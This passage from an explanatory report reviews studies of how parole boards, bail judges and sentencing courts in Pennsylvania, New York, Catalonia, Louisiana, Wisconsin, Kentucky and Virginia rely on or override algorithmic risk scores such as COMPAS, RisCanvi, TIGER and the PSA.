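### The fall in rearrests

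For 10,381 people released from 2011 to 2013, Berk compared arrests before and after the forecasts became available, allowing for a trend over time. The odds of a non-violent arrest while under supervision were multiplied by 0.81, and the odds of a violent arrest by 0.66. Before the change, the odds of arrest compared with no arrest were about 0.48 for non-violent crime and 0.05 for violent crime. The share of people arrested therefore fell from about 35% to 30%:

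before = (0.48 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.48 + 0.05) = 35%

after = (0.39 + 0.03) / (1 + 0.39 + 0.03) = 30%

Berk describes the decline from 35% to 30% as roughly half of what the board could have achieved by releasing only people forecast to have no arrest, which was projected to cut rearrests from 58% to 27%. In relative terms it looks closer to a quarter, since the actual decline was about 14% and the projected decline was 53%.

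The board's decisions seem unlikely to have produced even this smaller decline. If the board had stopped releasing 4 of every 62 people it previously released and changed nothing else, rearrests would have fallen from 35% to 30% only if nearly all four would have been rearrested, and no forecast was that accurate. The board might instead have denied release to many risky prisoners and released safer ones in their place, but the 2012 hearings show little sign of that.

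Berk suggests that members may have used the forecasts more in 2013, once they were routine, or that discussions about the forecasts made members read the files more carefully. Changes in parole supervision or policing could also have reduced arrests at that time. Berk knew of no such change, but the comparison cannot rule one out. When Berk allowed for more complicated trends, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

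Nobody in the Pennsylvania study saw an explanation of the forecasts, so the study cannot show whether explanations would have helped. Researchers also have no second deployment to check the results against, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other tool of this kind in use.

### New York: a required score and a different aim

A 2011 law required New York's parole board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted COMPAS. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) examined whether the board's decisions from 2012 to 2015 followed risk. Instead of using the COMPAS scores, Laqueur and Copus trained their own model on 4,168 men whom the board had released, using 91 facts such as age, sentence and arrest history. The model predicted any arrest within three years with an AUC of 0.79.

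The men the board released and the men it refused had similar predicted risks. Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have released more than twice as many people without raising the share arrested, or released the same number and roughly halved that share. Doubling releases at the same arrest rate would still roughly double the number of arrests among parolees, which the state would have to weigh against the extra years people would otherwise spend in prison.

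The estimate depends on the risk of people whom the board refused to release, and the board may have had information about them that the model lacked. Laqueur and Copus tested this with 6,784 men who left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted their arrests accurately overall but slightly underestimated arrests for violent crimes. The men were older at release than at their original hearings, which may have made the model look more accurate than it would have been if they had been released then. However, the main conclusion still held when the researchers assumed that refused prisoners were twice as risky as predicted.

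The board may lawfully consider the seriousness of the crime, so a member who accepts a low risk score can still refuse release because they think a murderer deserves more time. Such a refusal is not under-reliance on the score, and explaining the score would not settle a disagreement about what parole is for. A 2021 report by the Vera Institute of Justice, cited by Laqueur and Copus, examined 168 hearings that ended in refusal. Most of the prisoners had low COMPAS scores, and the board typically cited the original crime.

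The release rate rose from just under 20% in 2012–2015 to 31% in 2017 and 44% in 2018, years after the board adopted COMPAS. Laqueur and Copus mention critical press coverage and the appointment of six new board members as possible causes. The board's membership may have affected release decisions more than COMPAS did.

An American Civil Liberties Union analysis of parole in Alabama found that opposition at the hearing sharply reduced an applicant's chance of release, while a low-risk rating made little difference (Holmes, 2026, *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes*). Alabama does not let applicants speak at their own hearings.

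### Catalonia: agreement that nobody has measured

Prison staff in Catalonia seem to depart far less often from their risk tool, RisCanvi, which informs decisions about temporary leave, transfers and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that psychologists, social workers and other staff assess each prisoner about every six months. The assessment covers 10 items, or 43 for violent offenders and others who need a fuller one. A statistical formula turns the answers into a low, medium or high risk rating, which one of about a hundred "validators" accepts or changes.

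An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' rating matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more", which implies that they override it in at most one case in 20. This figure is an estimate, not a count, and it covers the risk rating rather than the release decision. Prisoners can be refused release despite a low rating or released despite a high one.

High agreement could reflect automation bias, but it could also arise because staff supply the answers that the formula uses. A psychologist who considers a prisoner dangerous may score the items accordingly and then have no reason to override the result. The experiment by Portela and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all participants the same completed cases, but it could not show what happens in prisons.

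An audit by Eticas found RisCanvi's calculations "opaque" and frontline staff confused about how it determined risk. Eticas's chief executive, Gemma Galdon Clavell, told Euronews (2024) that nobody was measuring how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions. Without such data, nobody can tell whether staff's rare overrides correct errors.

The tool makes many errors for validators to correct. According to a 2014 official report, it rated 77% of people who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. An outside researcher calculated that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong, which means that about 18% of people rated medium or high reoffended. Together, these figures imply that about 5% of those rated low did. The ratings are informative, but a validator who reads "high risk" as "will reoffend" will usually be wrong.

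A separate audit for the Catalan government, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found AUCs of 0.65 to 0.68 for predicting reoffending after release. It recommended replacing the formula with a machine-learning model that would also show how much each factor contributed to a prisoner's rating. The auditors believed that showing these contributions would help staff interpret individual ratings. The experiments on reoffending give little reason to expect that it would improve decisions, though it might help staff notice a wrong entry.

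The government planned to update RisCanvi in 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025). The newspaper also reported that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents from 2017 to 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or it had expired. Staff therefore had no current rating to follow or reject for those prisoners.

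### Louisiana: a score that decides who gets a hearing

Louisiana has removed its parole board's discretion to release thousands of prisoners. Its corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed a risk score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to identify prisoners who needed counselling, treatment or job training. The parole board began considering it in 2018. Since 1 August 2024, under the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the board can grant parole only to people whom an approved instrument rates as low risk. Prisoners must also have a clean disciplinary record for three years, complete various programmes and win a unanimous vote.

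ProPublica reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. In the first four and a half months, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the scores. National experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to automatically exclude prisoners from parole.

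Before the new law, the parole board could question a risk score. At a hearing in 2021, a member asked about Alonzo Allen's moderate rating: "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" The warden praised Allen's work in prison, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he had a steady job and had not violated his parole, though one success does not prove that the score was wrong. Under the new law, Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old with the same rating and a similar record, lost his parole hearing.

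The board can still refuse to release a prisoner whom the score rates as low risk, but it can no longer release one rated moderate or high risk, even if the score overstates the risk. Prisoners also cannot change most of the inputs, such as age at first arrest and past parole violations. Explaining a moderate or high score cannot improve the board's reliance on it, because the board has no decision to make in those cases. An explanation could still help a prisoner find a mistake in the record or help legislators judge the rule.

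TIGER once helped people get out of prison. LSU describes a man who left after 44 years partly because the tool rated him as low risk.

A later ProPublica analysis found that the board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about 48% to 26%. If the share had stayed at 48%, the board would have paroled about 343 people, so roughly three quarters of the drop came from holding fewer hearings. The risk rule contributed to the fall in hearings, but so did the stricter disciplinary rule and a shrinking pool of eligible prisoners after earlier reforms. The risk rule also did not make the board more willing to release the people it still saw, even though a growing share of them had low-risk ratings. New members and the unanimity requirement probably made the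 board stricter.

The rule will eventually affect fewer people, because the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) ended parole for most offences committed from 1 August 2024. Its *Act No. 158* (2025) created a separate route for some people facing deportation, which requires approval from the governor and the district attorney but does not list a low-risk score among its conditions. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, May 2026) reported a Crime and Justice Institute projection that the restrictions on parole would double the state's prison population by 2034.

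## Risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions

Louisiana's parole board cannot release someone whose risk score is too high, but American judges who set bail or pass sentence can usually overrule a score, and often do. States have made the scores advisory at sentencing, according to *Assessing Risk*. Bail decisions are the easiest place to study whether judges' overrides correct a score's errors or add new ones, because the law gives judges a narrow aim and a missed court date or new arrest becomes known before the trial.

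### A randomised trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in the county. In each case, the judge had an even chance of receiving a report from the PSA, the points-based pretrial tool. A fixed formula turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

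The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by choosing a signature bond when the formula recommended cash bail. Receiving the PSA raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge would therefore have agreed with most of the recommendations without seeing them. The same was apparently true of Pennsylvania's parole board and its forecasts.

The PSA did not make judges' decisions detectably more accurate. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again, or demanded cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Neither error became significantly more or less common. The PSA changed few decisions, so it could not have changed their accuracy much.

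These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The judge might also have learned from the PSA and applied the lesson in cases without it, which would hide part of its effect, although an earlier analysis found no sign of this. The trial compared the whole PSA report with no report, so it cannot show whether seeing the factors behind a score helps.

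### Measuring accuracy when some outcomes are unseen

Nobody knows what people held to cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's accuracy with and without the PSA anyway. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, with these invented results:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 585 |
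| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 135 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 300 | 280 |

Harmful releases can be counted directly, and the PSA reduces them by 5. The bottom row includes the unnecessary demands for cash bail but doesn't separate them out. However, because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If that number is N, the judge demanded cash bail unnecessarily from N − 560 people without the PSA and N − 585 with it. That is 25 fewer with the PSA, whatever N is.

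change in errors = change in releases with a new arrest − change in releases without one = (135 − 140) − (585 − 560) = −30

The calculation shows how many errors the PSA prevents, but not how many the judge makes in total. It also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

Judging the formula on its own is harder because it never made the final decision. When it recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the records show what happened under the signature bond. But when it recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, they don't show what would have happened under the formula's recommendation. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed. The range was narrow enough to show that following the formula alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions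 did.

Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad each type of error is. The judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower values the results were inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any value the researchers tested. They also tested Llama 3, a now outdated language model, and found that it too was harsher than the judge.

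### Good and bad overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

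A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both assess risk equally well, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so no one knew how they would have behaved if released. The researchers could estimate this because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so every judge saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Many judges released nearly all low-risk defendants, so the line did not have to extend far.

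About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides raised the overall rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though this estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and their decisions also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants.

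The better judges did not override more or less often than the others, and their experience, politics, race and gender did not set them apart. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but the researchers tested many characteristics, and one could easily stand out by chance. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. They differed mainly in how they used other information:

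- The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a particularly good sign of risk.
- They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
- After a hearing for someone accused of a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed.

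In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money. Explaining the score would probably not make a weaker judge better, because the explanation would list facts that both groups already used in much the same way.

These results conflict only partly with those from Dane County, because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well an algorithm ranks defendants, holding the number released constant. The Dane County researchers tested a formula whose cut-off led it to recommend cash bail too readily. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still come with recommendations that are too harsh. The settings also differed. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from the report before hearings that lasted less than five minutes,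 so they had little chance to learn anything useful that the algorithm lacked.

### Overrides in New York City

New York City's release assessment predicts whether people will return to court. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which administers the assessment, says the report for judges shows how the assessment arrived at its score and recommendation. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared its recommendations on release without bail or supervision with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

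| Most serious charge | Judge granted release when the tool recommended it | Judge refused release when the tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Non-violent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

Judges overrode 70% of the tool's recommendations to release people charged with violent felonies, even though they could see how it had calculated them.

Bronx judges followed 72% of the tool's recommendations to release people in non-violent felony cases, compared with about 40% in Manhattan. This agreement may reflect leniency, since a judge who released everyone would match every recommendation to release, and Bronx judges also released more people against the tool's advice. Goh and colleagues warn that they cannot tell whether judges looked at the recommendations at all.

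The pattern by charge suggests that judges were often thinking about danger. They followed only 11% of recommendations to release people facing violent felony charges involving firearms, compared with 48% for assault. Yet people charged with felony weapons offences are more likely than others to return to court, other things being equal. New York law does not let judges set bail because they think someone is a risk to public safety, so these overrides may be unlawful as well as wrong about who will return to court. Some judges may instead believe, wrongly, that people facing serious charges are more likely to abscond.

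Overrides also widened racial gaps. The tool recommended release for almost equal shares of Black and white people charged with violent felonies. Judges released 26% of the Black people and 43% of the white people with that recommendation. Adjusting for factors including criminal history and unstable housing reduced the 17-point gap to 9 points. The tool had already counted both, so judges seem to have counted them twice, like the lay participants in Green and Chen's experiments.

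When the tool recommended release and the judge agreed, 90% of defendants attended every court date. That figure doesn't show how the people judges detained would have behaved. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, provides better evidence by comparing judges. In the study, 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

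Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. These results suggest that stricter judges could release many more people without increasing crime. They are weaker evidence that the tool helps judges choose whom to release, because a lenient judge who ignored the tool would still have agreed with most of its recommendations to release.

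### A recommendation without new information

Judges usually receive a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one affects their decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two effects using a change in Kentucky law. Court staff gave defendants between 0 and 24 points and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the scoring method stayed the same.

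About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third of this group without money bail. After the law took effect, the share rose by 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Albright also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk, who had nearly the same scores. Before the law, those just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is the estimated effect of the recommendation. It is large given that judges released only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off without money bail.

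The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore, so some may have been reacting to information they had not used before. Albright estimates that judges already used the level in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Release also rose by about 15 points among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low-risk without a score.

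Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if someone committed a crime after release. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that the recommendation "changed judges' incentives". The results show that judges were responding to more than information about risk, but they do not establish that blame was the reason. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes. Agreeing was also slightly easier, because the law required judges to give a reason for an override, though a few words were enough.

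Whatever the reason, judges changed how much they relied on the score even though neither the score nor their understanding of it had improved. A court that introduces explanations and recommendations together could easily attribute the recommendations' effect to the explanations.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges may consider much more than the risk of another crime when sentencing. In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores to divert low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below and just above the cut-off for recommending diversion. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore responded to the scores, but they diverted fewer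 than half of the people recommended for diversion.

The scores shifted punishment from low-risk to high-risk defendants without changing the overall incarceration rate. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this disappointing result. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get higher risk scores, but judges have traditionally been lenient with the young because they consider them less to blame. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) discusses this conflict. In Virginia, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

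A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may accept the forecast but think prison is the wrong punishment, just as a parole board member may accept a low score and still refuse release. The published version of the study, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes such departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". It estimates that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants, a tradeoff that cannot be judged by how accurate the scores are.

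Judges also departed from the scores in ways that are harder to defend, showing more leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities in sentencing grew in the courts that responded most to the scores.

The results for sex offenders resemble those in Kentucky. Virginia's rules let judges use a high score to justify a longer sentence but offered no reduction for a low one. Sentences for sex offenders still fell on average. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have served as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient.

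### When courts work around the tool

The risk of blame can also make a score less attractive to officials. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that a score that misrepresents someone's risk can undermine the legitimacy of the official who uses it. Judges also hear from people who can pressure them directly. In older courtroom observations described in the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *From the Archives*, judges more often sided with the prosecutor when the prosecutor's position differed from the release tool's recommendation. This was especially true in the uncommon cases where the prosecutor favoured release but the tool did not recommend it, so prosecutors also pushed judges towards release.

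Judges sometimes ignore risk scores, in which case explaining the scores cannot help them. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials about a sentencing instrument in Pennsylvania, separate from the parole board's forecasts, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Pruss attributes this mainly to how the courts were organised, not to distrust of algorithms. Counties handled background reports on defendants differently, the sentencing commission had altered the instrument after years of criticism, and judges were poorly informed about it.

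Staff can also influence a judge's reliance on the score before the judge sees it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend an override with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The sociologist Angèle Christin has described court staff who adjust the information they enter until the tool gives the score they think is right. A judge who follows that score may be relying on the staff's opinion.

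### *State v. Loomis* and written warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not contest the score's accuracy because the owner of COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighed the facts about him.

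In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis*. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records used to calculate his risk score. That would let him find a conviction listed by mistake, but not learn how much it had raised his score or whether the formula was faulty.

The court did not order disclosure. It ruled that judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required written warnings in any background report that contains a COMPAS score. These state, among other things, that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

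The warnings are the same for every defendant, so they can't help a judge tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one. At best, they could make judges rely less on all scores.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in a 2021 experiment with 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants judged past defendants whose later behaviour was known. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions, and did not make them better at identifying who would reoffend. Simpler wording made little difference. In a version with striking graphics, feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the advice less, but mainly when the advice was closer to the truth.

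Judges might respond differently, because they see the same warnings in case after case and must give reasons for their sentences. Nobody appears to have compared Wisconsin judges' reliance on COMPAS before and after the ruling. Still, the experiment's result is consistent with the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, in which telling people that a model was fragile did not make them trust its predictions less.
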